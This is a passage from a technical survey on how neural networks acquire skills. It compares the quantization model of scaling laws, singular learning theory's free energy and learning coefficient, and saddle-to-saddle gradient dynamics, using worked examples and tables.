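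The slope near −1 could come partly from word frequencies, which follow Zipf's law and also have a slope of about −1. In most of the clusters, all the examples have the same next token, so counting clusters may partly amount to counting words. However, the researchers inspected the clusters and found that the examples in each one usually had more in common than the next word.

Even a perfect count of skills would not show the order in which the model learned them, because the clusters come from one model at the end of its training. Testing whether the model learns skills in order of frequency would require finding when each cluster's skill emerged and comparing that time with the cluster's size.

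### Does learning come in separate pieces at all?

Michaud and colleagues raise the main objection to their own hypothesis. Language models usually improve gradually, so it might be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process than to suppose that most tasks draw on many hidden skills. Larger models might also solve a problem differently from smaller ones, instead of using the same skills plus some new ones.

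The polygenic reply to this objection is hard to refute, because enough small steps can add up to any smooth curve. It needs support from cases where the steps can be seen in something other than the loss curve. Minniti and colleagues built such a case from 32 tasks. The answer to each task is the NAND of two bits, which is 0 if both bits are 1 and 1 otherwise. One bit appears directly in the input, at a position that only this task uses. The network has to compute the other bit as the parity of three input bits, and eight tasks share this parity.

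The lowest possible loss depends on how many of the two bits the network has learned. If it has learned neither, the best it can do is assign a probability of three quarters to 1, for an average loss of 0.81 bits. If it has learned one, then half the time that bit is 0, so the answer must be 1 and the loss is zero. The other half of the time, 0 and 1 are equally likely and the loss is 1 bit, so the average is 0.5 bits. With both bits the loss is zero. On the task examined closely, the network learned the private bit at about step 750. Its loss then stayed near 0.5 bits for more than 10,000 steps, until it learned the shared parity and the loss collapsed.

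A polygenic sample can therefore produce a staircase whose steps match separate pieces of knowledge. But this result comes from one run on one task, and Minniti and colleagues note that the levels alone do not prove that the network computes the two bits separately.

Samples from real text have no known levels. Splitting the loss on each example by direction, as Kangaslahti and colleagues did to find the skill of carrying a digit, gives better evidence for polygenic samples than a loss curve with several drops. It doesn't settle whether skills are discrete, because a sudden change along one direction could combine several partly learned computations. Minniti and colleagues make the same point about sudden improvements on whole tasks.

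#### Recovering skills from a training run

Minniti and colleagues also tried to extract a full list of skills from a small transformer. They trained it on 300 examples to write numbers below one million in English words, so that 346 becomes "three hundred forty six". Throughout training, they estimated how much each update would improve the prediction of each word, then looked for groups of predictions that improved at the same times. Each prediction either belonged to a group or did not, and each group had one curve of progress over time. They kept adding groups until the next one would have explained less than 3% of the variation in its layer.

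This gave 13 candidate skills. Three of them made nearly all their progress before the first saved checkpoint, and the others did so in separate periods between about steps 250 and 1,500. A second model built from the 13 groups, with 36% of the transformer's parameters, picked the same next word as the transformer 85% of the time.

The all-or-nothing groups explained 53%, 53% and 45% of the variation in the three layers, measured on predictions kept out of the fit. A standard decomposition with the same number of components, but without the all-or-nothing restriction, explained between 75% and 79%. Part of the gap arises because about a fifth of the measured effects were harmful. An update that improved some predictions made others worse, and the all-or-nothing groups can only represent improvements. Separate skills are a useful summary of this network's training, but they leave about half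 of the variation unexplained, even on a task whose rules fit into a short computer program.

The number of skills also depends on the setting, as it did with the gradient clusters. With a finer division into 22 groups, the later groups tended to be less frequent, as frequency order predicts. They also involved changes to more of the network, which Minniti and colleagues used as a rough measure of complexity. Simplicity order and the ratio of use frequency to conditional complexity predict the same sequence, so the result does not favour any of the three predictions. Minniti and colleagues have not tested the method on natural language, and they say it is unclear whether the picture extends to complex skills that may develop gradually.

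### Other explanations for the exponents

The remaining evidence that skills in language models can be counted is indirect. If the quantization model is right, we can infer something about how often skills are used from the exponents of the scaling laws. But the loss could follow a power law for other reasons.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), Yizhou Liu derives three power laws, each for a different resource. None of them depends on how often each skill is used in the data.

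- Width, m, is the number of dimensions in the vectors that carry information through the model. A model has to represent far more features than it has dimensions, so it gives them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlaps cause interference, which adds a loss proportional to 1/m.
- Depth, ℓ, is the number of layers. The layers mostly do similar work, and together they reduce the error in the way that averaging many noisy estimates does. This adds a loss proportional to 1/ℓ.
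- Training time, τ, matters because of how a language model produces probabilities. To make one token nearly certain, its internal scores have to grow very large, and the gradient shrinks as they grow. The resulting loss falls as τ^(−1/3).

A model of width m and depth ℓ has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow in proportion, N rises as m³, and the loss due to limited size falls as N^(−1/3). The Chinchilla scaling law has a parameter exponent of 0.34. Liu fitted the three-part formula to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs with the lowest losses and found exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width (predicted 1), 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth (predicted 1) and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data (predicted 1/3). The average error in the predicted loss was 0.4%.

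Liu compares skills under the frequency-order theory to bricks in a basket, where a larger model holds more of them. Under superposition, Liu compares them to gases in a bottle, where all the skills are present at once and a larger model holds them with less interference. Liu accepts the first theory for linear models trained with squared error, where a power law in the data produces a power law in the loss.

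The parity experiments of Michaud and colleagues do not fit the interference account. They used nonlinear networks and cross-entropy loss, and the exponents still changed with the frequencies of the subtasks. But those networks had only two possible answers, so they differ greatly from a model that picks the next token from a large vocabulary. Both accounts could also be partly right, with interference shaping the mean loss while networks still learn common skills before rare ones.

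#### One exponent or several?

Liu's analysis also casts doubt on the exponent of 0.083 that Michaud and colleagues used. That exponent describes the raw mean loss of the Pythia models, whereas α in the quantization model describes the loss above its floor. Early scaling laws treated the whole loss as reducible. If the true law is instead L = e + c/N^0.34, where e is the floor, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the raw loss gives an apparent exponent of about 0.34 times the reducible share of the loss, or 0.085 if a quarter of the loss is reducible. A true exponent of 0.34 would change the predicted slope of the cluster sizes from −1.08 to −1.34.

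Exponents also depend on which part of a curve the researcher fits. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on a hierarchy of parity tasks in which the number of tasks doubled at each level, while the frequency of each task fell by a slightly larger factor. The frequencies of all the tasks, ranked from most to least used, then approximately follow a power law, which suggests how language could acquire one. When they varied the width of the network, the fitted parameter exponents came within 6% of the theoretical values. The data exponents were less stable. In one run, the fitted exponent was 0.29 and the predicted one 0.25, but fitting only the earlier half of the same stretch gave 0.43, and the later half gave 0.12. Minniti and colleagues conclude that a scaling curve alone cannot establish the mechanism behind it.

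Xu and colleagues provide a more demanding test, because they compared formulas over a grid of model sizes and data sizes instead of fitting a single curve. In the usual additive law, having less data costs a small model as much as a large one. Michaud's 2026 essay *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis* replaces this with a law based on the number of skills, K, that a model can learn:

K = 1 / (A/N + B/n^(1/(1+α))), and L = e + K^(−α)

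Here A and B are constants, and n is the number of distinct training tokens. If the parameters and the data would each allow 1,000 skills on their own, the model learns 500, whereas the original quantization model predicts 1,000. Xu and colleagues also propose a version called SoftQ, which adds a constant that controls how abruptly the scarcer resource becomes the only limit. They fitted these laws and an older one, which Muennighoff and colleagues designed for repeated data, to 20 combinations of model and data size. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted loss.

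| Law | Fitted constants | Error on all 20 combinations | Error when predicting the largest data size from the others | Error on a separate set of runs by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive (Chinchilla) | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The Quanta law has the fewest constants and still fits better than both older laws, which supports the idea that parameters and data limit a single shared quantity. That quantity need not be a number of discrete skills, since any measure of what a model has learned could be used in the same formula. SoftQ fits even better, but the constant responsible for the improvement was obtained by fitting the data, not derived from a theory of skills.

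In the SoftQ fit, the loss of a model of unlimited size falls as n^(−0.125), which corresponds to α = 0.14. This is the third estimate of α from language models, and each implies a different slope for the cluster sizes.

| Source of the estimate | α | Predicted slope of cluster sizes | Distance from the measured −1.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, raw loss | 0.083 | −1.08 | 0.16 |
| SoftQ fit to limited data | 0.14 | −1.14 | 0.10 |
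| Chinchilla law, loss above a floor | 0.34 | −1.34 | 0.10 |

The estimates come from different models and texts, so they need not agree. But all three predictions lie within the stated uncertainty of 0.2, so the cluster sizes would have seemed to support the quantization model whichever estimate was used. Changing the training data would be a stronger test than fitting another curve. The quantization model predicts that the exponents would change if the same architecture were trained on texts with different skill frequencies, whereas Liu's account predicts that they would stay close to one third.

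## What order follows from weighing loss against complexity?

The quantization model treats all skills as equally complex, so the order in which a network learns them depends only on how useful they are. In Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, solutions can differ in complexity, and each solution's complexity is weighed against its loss.

The learner in this theory is Bayesian and does not follow a gradient. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution over all possible parameter settings. It then multiplies each setting's weight by the probability of the observed data under that setting, and rescales the weights to get the posterior. If a setting has a mean loss of L on n samples, the probability of those samples under it is e^(−nL), so small differences in loss matter more as n grows. With 1,000 samples, a loss 0.01 nats higher divides a setting's weight by about 22,000.

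A single setting has almost no weight by itself, so the useful quantity is the total weight of a region of similar settings. That total depends on how low the loss gets in the region and on how many settings there come close to that minimum.

### Measuring complexity by volume

Take a solution and collect the nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of its own. As ε shrinks, so does the volume V(ε) of this set. The learning coefficient λ says how fast:

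V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number, often 1. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives two examples. If the loss is w², with one parameter w, the values of w whose loss is within ε of the minimum lie between −√ε and √ε. That interval has length 2√ε, so λ = 1/2. If the loss is an ordinary quadratic bowl in d parameters, each parameter contributes 1/2, so λ = d/2.

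The other example is the loss a²b². It is zero whenever a or b is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a single point. The area within ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^(1/2)·log(1/ε), so m = 2 and λ is only 1/2, even though there are two parameters. If a and b both range from −1 to 1, tightening ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the share of settings within the tolerance from 33% to 5.6%. For the bowl a² + b², the share falls from 0.8% to 0.008%.

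*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) describes the coefficient λ as the number of extra bits needed to specify a solution when we halve an already small tolerance. A low λ means the parameters need little precision.

Neural networks have many parameter settings like the cross. If a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. Once the network uses that neuron, its incoming weights can no longer vary freely. In the simplest cases, each free direction lost raises λ by a half. A new skill adds complexity by removing free directions, and the ones that remain are why λ can be far below half the number of parameters.

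### The free energy of a region

The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total weight, which is the integral of e^(−nL(w)) times the prior over the region. A region with lower free energy has a larger share of the posterior.

A rough argument shows what it depends on. Let L now stand for the lowest loss in the region. Settings whose loss is above L by much more than 1/n have lost nearly all their weight, while those within 1/n have kept most of it. The total weight is therefore about e^(−nL) times the volume V(1/n), which is proportional to n^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n. Watanabe's theorem makes this exact for large n:

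F_n = n·L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where w₀ is the best parameter setting and L_n is the loss on the n samples. The same expansion holds locally, with each region having its own best loss and its own λ. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, write the local form as

F_n(region) ≈ nL + λ log n + c

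where c absorbs the smaller terms, including the effect of the prior.

The two main terms can also be read as message lengths. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, consider a sender who transmits n samples by first describing a model and then encoding the data with it. A more precise description of the model shortens the data part, but specifying the model more finely than a tolerance of about 1/n brings no gain. They prove that the extra length, compared with a sender who already knows the true distribution, can be as low as λ log n plus smaller terms. Their proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters matches the data distribution exactly, which is unlikely for a language model and real text.

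### When a complex solution overtakes a simple one

Let solution A be simple, and let solution B have a lower loss and a higher learning coefficient. Write ΔL for the loss that B saves and Δλ for the complexity that it adds. Leaving out the constants, the free energies are equal when n·ΔL = Δλ·log n, or

n / log n = Δλ / ΔL

The left side increases with n once n is above 3, so there is only one crossover. A has the lower free energy before the crossover and B has it after. The crossover happens at a smaller n when B reduces the loss a lot for each unit of complexity.

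In the invented example, closing quotation marks saves 0.001 nats per unit of complexity, so Δλ/ΔL is 1,000 and the crossover is at about 9,100 samples. In the text with the most ledgers, long addition saves 0.002 nats per unit and its crossover is at about 4,200 samples, so it comes first even though it is ten times as complex. In the text with fewer ledgers, its crossover is at about 25,000 samples, after the quotation skill. These figures assume that the two skills' savings and complexities can be added together.

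The formula also implies that each time a new region takes over, the loss falls and the complexity rises. As n grows, nL grows faster than λ log n, so a region can take over only if its loss is lower than the leading region's. If its λ were lower too, it would have been ahead from the start, apart from the effect of the constants.

Chen and colleagues also show that, along a sequence of takeovers, each step reduces loss by less per unit of added complexity than the one before. A solution that would break this pattern never dominates the posterior. Suppose that A has a loss of 1 and no complexity, B has a loss of 0.9 and a complexity of 10, and C has a loss of 0.2 and a complexity of 20. B would overtake A when n/log n reaches 100, but C overtakes A at 25. If B is a first skill and C adds a second skill that makes the first valuable, the posterior moves to both skills at once.

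### The toy model of superposition

Chen and colleagues tested the crossover formula in a network small enough to calculate the losses and some of the learning coefficients exactly. Each input is a list of six numbers. One of them, chosen at random, has a value between 0 and 1, and the others are zero. The network compresses the six numbers into two and is trained to reconstruct all six, with squared error as the loss. Researchers at Anthropic had introduced this kind of network to study superposition.

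The network has 18 parameters. Each of its six inputs has an arrow in the plane, which takes two numbers, and each of its six outputs has a bias. In the solutions that matter here, the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A hexagon uses all six inputs, while a pentagon leaves one out.

The learning coefficient λ of each of these shapes is half the number of parameter directions that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, so 17 of the 18 directions affect the hexagon's loss and λ = 8.5. The pentagon has three more free directions, because small changes to the unused arrow and its bias don't affect the loss, so λ = 7. In a variant of the pentagon, the network always outputs 1/12, the average value, for the ignored input, and changes in those three directions affect the loss again.

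| Solution | Loss | λ, exact | λ, estimated (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.9) |
| Pentagon with a constant guess for the sixth input | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.3) |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.6) |

Moving from the pentagon to the hexagon lowers the loss by 0.0206 and adds 1.5 units of complexity. The ratio of added complexity to the reduction in loss is 73, which puts the crossover at about 445 samples. The hexagon also has larger weights, which are less probable under the prior. Including this raises the predicted crossover to 601 samples.

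The researchers then sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and sorted the samples by shape. The posterior shifted from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 data points. Sorting by shape became unreliable below 400. The formula is accurate only for large n, so its agreement with these results at a few hundred data points is good evidence that it can work in practice. However, the model had only 18 parameters, and the formula depends on a prior term that nobody would know for a large network.

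#### What happened under gradient descent

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent on a fixed set of 1,000 samples. One group of 30 runs started near a four-cornered shape, which made transitions easier to see, but only a minority of these runs had transitions. A second group of 400 runs started from samples of the posterior at n = 100.

In both groups, the loss stayed for long periods on plateaus, at values that matched the known shapes. The researchers tracked complexity with an estimator from Lau and colleagues, which takes noisy gradient steps around the current parameters, with a pull back towards the starting point, and measures how far the loss rises on average. The estimate of λ is that rise multiplied by n/log n. Whenever the loss stepped down, the estimate stepped up, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

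The complexity estimates are less accurate than the loss measurements. They were negative for the least complex shapes because the noisy steps slid into a different shape with a lower loss, but the shapes were still in the right order. The estimator does better where it can settle near a good solution. Lau and colleagues checked it against known values in networks that only multiply matrices, with up to 100 million parameters. Urdshals and colleagues applied it to Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and found that models with higher estimates were harder to compress. They note that the true values for large transformers are unknown.

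The staircases went in the predicted direction, but their steps differed from the posterior's. Some runs went from a four-cornered shape to the pentagon and then to the pentagon with a constant guess. None went from the pentagon to the hexagon. By the formula, the posterior at 1,000 samples favours the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1. The constant-guess pentagon does not overtake the plain one until about 1,600 samples, and it never becomes the most probable shape, because the hexagon has the same complexity and a lower loss.

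### From posteriors to training runs

Watanabe's theorem describes how a posterior changes as the number of samples, n, grows, but training happens over steps, often with n fixed. Chen and colleagues kept n at 1,000 throughout their runs, so the formula picks out one best shape and gives no sequence. To get a sequence, we have to assume that training steps act like samples. That assumption is more natural for a language model that sees each sample once.

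Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis: whenever training moves a network from one solution to another, the posterior also switches from favouring the first to favouring the second at some sample size n. Their free-energy curves supported this for most of the transitions they saw but were inconclusive for two at low n. Training normally lowers the loss, so the hypothesis mainly rules out moves to a solution with both lower loss and lower complexity. It does not predict when a transition happens or which of several possible transitions comes next. If it is true, complexity should rise during training, but skills need not appear in order of loss saved per unit of complexity.

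A posterior can shift its weight to a distant region as soon as the free energies cross, but gradient descent has to travel there and may find no downhill path. Chen and colleagues suggest that the move to the hexagon could be possible in training but very unlikely at any given step.

Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried to predict the waiting time before a transition. Following the chemistry of reaction rates, this time should depend exponentially on the change in free energy. Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks to add numbers modulo 53. In 168 of them, performance on unseen sums jumped some time after the network had memorized the training sums. The waiting times in these runs followed the expected trend, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation. On 60 toy models of superposition,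 the direction of the trend depended on how the analysis detected transitions, and Lakkapragada called the result inconclusive. This is a weak test of the theory because reaction rates in chemistry depend on the height of the barrier between two states, and Lakkapragada measured only the difference in free energy between the states, leaving the barrier to future work.

Other results give some reason to expect a connection. According to *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Valle-Perez and colleagues estimated the Bayesian posterior over functions that fit the training data perfectly, and found that it correlated well with how often gradient descent arrived at each function. This result concerns where training ends, so it does not show the order in which a network learns things along the way. There is also evidence of a mismatch. Lau and colleagues trained an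 image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates of λ, although none of these settings appears in the free-energy formula.

#### The "Opposing staircases" problem

Levine calls the relation between the two kinds of learning a central open question, and as of September 2026 lists a version of it, "Opposing staircases", among the problems for mathematicians to solve. The problem concerns deep linear networks, which multiply their input by several matrices in a row. Such a network learns a set of independent patterns, called modes, and the data determine the strength s of each mode. With two matrices and suitable starting weights, each mode follows the same kind of S-shaped curve as the skills in the solvable model of Nam and colleagues. Stronger modes emerge earlier, and when the strengths are far enough apart, the loss falls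 in steps.

The problem is difficult even to state precisely. Each plateau lies near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions, whereas λ is defined at a minimum. The definition relies on the volume of settings at least as good as that point, to within ε, shrinking to zero as ε does. Near a saddle, many settings are better than the saddle, so that volume does not vanish. Levine suggests counting only the settings whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, whether above or below. The task is to find the right measure, compute it at each saddle, and prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls.

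A proof would establish the link in a case where the theories probably predict the same order. Lakkapragada's calculation for a network whose output is a d × d matrix of rank r gives λ = r(2d − r)/2, and the estimates for d = 100 followed this formula but were about 13% lower. By this formula, the kth mode learned adds d − k + 1/2 units of complexity, whichever mode it is. If something similar holds at the saddles, all the modes that could come next add the same complexity, so the strongest one reduces the loss most per unit of complexity. Gradient descent learns that one first anyway.

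### How gradient descent can favour simple solutions

Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, explain rising complexity without a posterior. They measure complexity by the number of units a network needs to compute its current function. A unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel or an attention head, depending on the type of network.

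Their explanation starts from the fact that a wide network can compute the same function as a narrow one. Suppose a network with one hidden neuron is trained until it stops improving. Copying the neuron and splitting its output weight between the copies gives a two-neuron network that computes the same function. Because the gradient is zero in the narrow network, it is also zero in the wide one. But this point is usually a saddle in the wide network, since the second neuron could lower the loss by computing something different. The best solutions of small networks thus reappear as saddles in larger ones.

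Paths connect these saddles. Two neurons with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. A neuron whose weights are all zero likewise stays at zero. As long as the parameters remain close to one of these arrangements, the wide network behaves like a narrow one. If it leaves a saddle by starting to use one more unit, it moves toward the best solution with that many units, which is the next saddle.

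Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why a network would add one unit at a time, depending on its architecture.

- In linear networks, the reason lies in the data. Near a saddle, the weights along each mode grow exponentially, at a rate given by that mode's strength. Suppose two modes have strengths 1 and 0.5 and both start at 0.001. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only 0.03.
- In simplified attention networks, the reason lies in the random starting weights. Growth there is faster than exponential, roughly dv/dt = v², so the largest unit pulls away from the rest. If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is still below 0.01 when the first reaches 1.

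Simulations matched several predictions that follow from this difference. Adding units shortened the plateaus in the attention networks but had little effect in the linear ones. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau after the first in the linear networks, while the attention networks kept theirs.

This "simplicity bias" implies that the network adds units gradually, not that it learns the least complex skill first. In the linear case, the network learns the strongest mode first, where a mode's strength combines how common a pattern is with how large its effect is. This strength corresponds to the product p_k·s_k that sets the growth rate in the model of Nam and colleagues. Complexity does not appear in that rate. Gradient descent follows the direction that grows fastest from its current position, whereas the free energy compares the solutions at the ends of the paths.

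The account covers saddles and connecting paths in deep networks, but it explains how training moves between them only for networks with two layers, and part of that analysis is heuristic. The network also has to start near one of the arrangements that imitate a narrower network, usually because its weights are very small. Larger random weights shorten the plateaus and can remove them. Networks that use the smooth tanh function probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general, because the proportional weights they develop early in training don't keep them on a suitable path.

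Work on other architectures supports the early part of this account. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that when a deep network with small weights leaves its starting saddle by the fastest route, a single direction dominates the weights of its deeper layers. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) analyses attention networks that start from small weights. In the first stage, the weights that determine where attention goes stay close to zero because their gradient vanishes at the start, while the other weights quickly line up along one direction.

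Gradient descent and the free energy conflict most clearly over when a network learns skills that are simple but hard to find. Levine cites a proof by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz that a two-layer network learning a function of a few of its inputs can also go from saddle to saddle. The wait before each stage depends on how many new inputs the network has to combine at once. Parity rules, for example, need few neurons, so loss–complexity order may place them early, but gradient descent may reach them late because no smaller group of the bits helps predict the answer.

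## When do the frequency order and the loss–complexity order agree?

The quantization model ranks skills without regard to their complexity, and the free energy compares whole solutions instead of single skills. Putting the quantization model's quantities into the free-energy formula gives a condition for when each skill reduces the loss enough to justify its complexity, and so for when the two theories predict the same order. No published paper seems to make this derivation. The closest published result is the ratio of use frequency to conditional complexity, which Minniti and colleagues derive from gradient descent.

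Suppose a network lacks skill k. Learning it would lower the mean loss by p_k·δ_k and raise the learning coefficient by Δλ_k. Leaving out the constant terms, the free energy on n samples is lower with the skill than without it when

n·p_k·δ_k > Δλ_k·log n

where the logarithm is natural. Dividing both sides by n·Δλ_k gives

p_k·δ_k / Δλ_k > (log n) / n

The left side depends only on the skill and the right side only on the number of samples. The right side is the minimum reduction in mean loss required per unit of added complexity. It is 0.0069 nats at 1,000 samples and 0.000014 nats at a million. As this threshold falls, the posterior adds skills in order of p_k·δ_k/Δλ_k, largest first, which is loss–complexity order. In the message-length terms of Urdshals and colleagues, a skill is worth adding once it shortens the encoded data by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

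The inequality also gives the number of examples needed to learn a skill. Skill k helps on about n·p_k of the n samples, so the posterior favours it once n·p_k exceeds (Δλ_k/δ_k)·log n. Michaud and colleagues assumed a fixed number τ for every skill. Here the number is larger for skills that are complex or reduce the loss only slightly per use, and it rises slowly with n. If Δλ/δ is 10, a skill used on 10% of samples needs about 65 examples, which it gets by 647 samples. A skill used on 0.1% needs about 117, which it gets by 116,700 samples, so the skill that is 100 times rarer is learned about 180 times later.

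If Δλ/δ is the same for all skills, the number of skills learned then grows as (n/log n)^(1/(1+α)) instead of n^(1/(1+α)). For α = 0.4 and a million samples, this changes the log–log slope of the loss curve from 0.286 to 0.265. Fitted data exponents vary by more than that with the range fitted, so a scaling curve could not confirm the difference.

### Three skills in four different orders

The figures in this example are invented.

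| Skill | Use frequency, p | Saving per use, δ (nats) | Added complexity, Δλ | Fall in mean loss, p·δ | p·δ/Δλ | Crossover (samples) | Uses by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.0050 | 1,457 | 146 |
| B | 0.02 | 1 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 647 | 13 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.0067 | 1,042 | 52 |

- Frequency order is A, C, B.
- Simplicity order is C, B, A.
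- Loss–complexity order is B, C, A.
- Usefulness order, which ranks skills by how much they lower the mean loss, is A, B, C.

A fixed threshold of 50 examples would give frequency order, with A learned at 500 samples, C at 1,000 and B at 2,500.

Some crossovers are sharper than others. Skill A lowers the mean loss a lot, so the posterior odds in its favour go from even to ten to one within about 27 more samples. The same shift takes about 260 samples for skill C. The constant terms can also change the order. If the prior gave the solution with skill B about a thousand times less weight, B would come after C. The prior also moved the crossover noticeably in the toy model of superposition.

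### How much can skills differ before the order changes?

If Δλ_k/δ_k is the same for every skill, loss–complexity order is exactly frequency order. Skills don't need equal complexities and equal savings for this to hold, because doubling both a skill's complexity and its savings per use leaves the ratio unchanged. If p_k·δ_k is the same for every skill, loss–complexity order is simplicity order.

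The more frequent of two skills also comes first in the loss–complexity order if the ratio of its frequency to the other's is larger than the same ratio for Δλ/δ, the complexity added per nat saved on each use. For example, if skill A is 5 times as frequent as skill B but adds 20 units of complexity per nat where B adds 2, A's Δλ/δ is 10 times as large, so B comes first.

Whether the orders agree in a real network therefore depends on how widely Δλ/δ varies compared with frequency. To illustrate, suppose frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4, and log(Δλ/δ) is normally distributed across skills, independently of frequency, with a standard deviation of log 2 or log 10. The table shows how often the rarer of two skills would come first in each case.

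| Skills compared (by frequency rank) | Δλ/δ typically varies by a factor of 2 | Δλ/δ typically varies by a factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 11 | 45% | 48% |
| 10 and 20 | 16% | 38% |
| 10 and 100 | Under 0.1% | 16% |

If Δλ/δ typically varies by a factor of 2, frequency predicts the broad order in which skills are learned but does not reliably predict the order of skills with similar frequencies. If it varies by a factor of 10, a skill 25 times rarer than another is still learned first about one time in six.

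Nobody seems to have measured this spread in a language model, and it would be hard to do. Even in the 18-parameter toy model of Chen and colleagues, where estimates can be checked against exact values, the estimated learning coefficients of the pentagon and the hexagon differed by 1.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1 if the errors are independent. The true difference, which is the complexity added in a single step, is 1.5.

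### Usefulness order without a complexity term

*The Semantic Landscape Paradigm for Neural Networks* (Gokhale, 2023) treats training as movement on a graph whose nodes are algorithms that the network's weights could implement. Each algorithm has a "fallibility", F, which is the sum over all possible inputs of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true output distribution and the algorithm's. This divergence is the extra loss from predicting with the wrong distribution, so F is zero only if the algorithm matches the true distribution on every input. The usefulness of a skill is the amount by which F falls when the network learns it.

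Gokhale compares fallibility to the energy of a physical system. In the free energy of singular learning theory, n·L corresponds to energy, and λ·log n comes from the volume of nearby solutions. Fallibility has no volume term, so it ranks the three example skills in the order A, B, C, which is also their order of usefulness.

The framework assumes this order rather than deriving it. Gokhale supposes that training has to cross a series of barriers, and that the fallibility F is proportional to 1/N_b after N_b crossings. Crossing the second barrier then removes half of the remaining fallibility, while crossing the eleventh removes about 9% of it. Gokhale notes that the relation needs to hold only on average, so a few skills may be learned out of order.

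Gokhale does derive the timing. If the barrier heights follow an exponential distribution and the waiting time grows exponentially with height, the time needed to cross N_b barriers grows as N_b^(1/μ), where μ is a constant below 1. The fallibility then falls as S^(−μ) with the number of training steps S and as n^(−μ) with the number of samples n. The exponent is the same for steps and samples, as in the quantization model. Comparison with language models suggests a μ of about 0.1, so training for ten times as many steps would cross only about 26% more barriers.

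Gokhale argues that useful skills are also the frequently used ones, because the fall in F is proportional to the number of extra tokens the network predicts better. But F as written counts each possible input once, however often it occurs, so a skill that helps with one very common phrase would barely change F. If we weight each input by its frequency, F becomes the mean loss above its floor, and learning skill k lowers it by p_k·δ_k.

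Complexity enters this framework through network size, because a larger network can implement more algorithms. Size determines which skills are available to a network, but it doesn't rank them.

### When parameters are limited

If skills take up different numbers of parameters, finding the set of skills with the lowest loss is a knapsack problem, in which each skill has a size and a value and the total size must not exceed the network's capacity. Suppose skills A, B and C need 10 parameters per unit of complexity, so they take up 200, 20 and 15 parameters respectively.

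| Parameters in the network | Best set of skills | Fall in mean loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 | C | 0.01 |
| 20 to 34 | B | 0.02 |
| 35 to 199 | B and C | 0.03 |
| 200 to 214 | A | 0.10 |
| 215 to 219 | A and C | 0.11 |
| 220 to 234 | A and B | 0.12 |
| 235 or more | A, B and C | 0.13 |

The best network with 200 parameters lacks two skills that the best network with 35 parameters has. Skill C appears and disappears several times as the network grows, so it has no single emergence size. This cannot happen in the quantization model, where a larger network has every skill of a smaller one. It also cannot happen under the free energy if savings and complexities add up, because each skill's savings then only have to be large enough for its own complexity, whatever other skills the network has.

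With thousands of small skills, swaps like these matter much less. Filling the network in order of p_k·δ_k per parameter, and stopping at the first skill that doesn't fit, falls short of the best possible set by at most the value of that one skill. The order is then nearly loss–complexity order, with parameters in place of the learning coefficient. Gradient descent may not find the best set, so the calculation describes only what a network of a given size could achieve.

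Minniti and colleagues derive scaling laws for skills of unequal size in a simpler case, where networks still learn skills in order of frequency but the parameters needed for the skill at rank k grow as k^g. The exponent for parameters then falls from α to α/(1 + g). For example, if a skill ten times further down the list needs twice as many parameters, g is 0.30, and an exponent of 0.40 falls to 0.31. If the number of examples needed grows as k^h, the exponent for samples is α/(1 + α + h). They tested the formulas only with g and h set to zero.

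### When training steps are limited

For training steps, the corresponding quantity is time. Minniti and colleagues find, as Nam and colleagues do, that a skill's progress per step is proportional to its use frequency, so the learning time is

T_k ≈ κ_k / (η·p_k)

where η is the learning rate and κ_k is the conditional complexity. A network that always learns the quickest available skill next learns them in order of p_k/κ_k. The saving per use does not appear separately, because a larger error produces a larger gradient and so a smaller κ_k. This order matches loss–complexity order if κ_k is proportional to Δλ_k/δ_k. There is no general reason why it should be, since κ_k depends on the route between the two solutions and Δλ_k does not.

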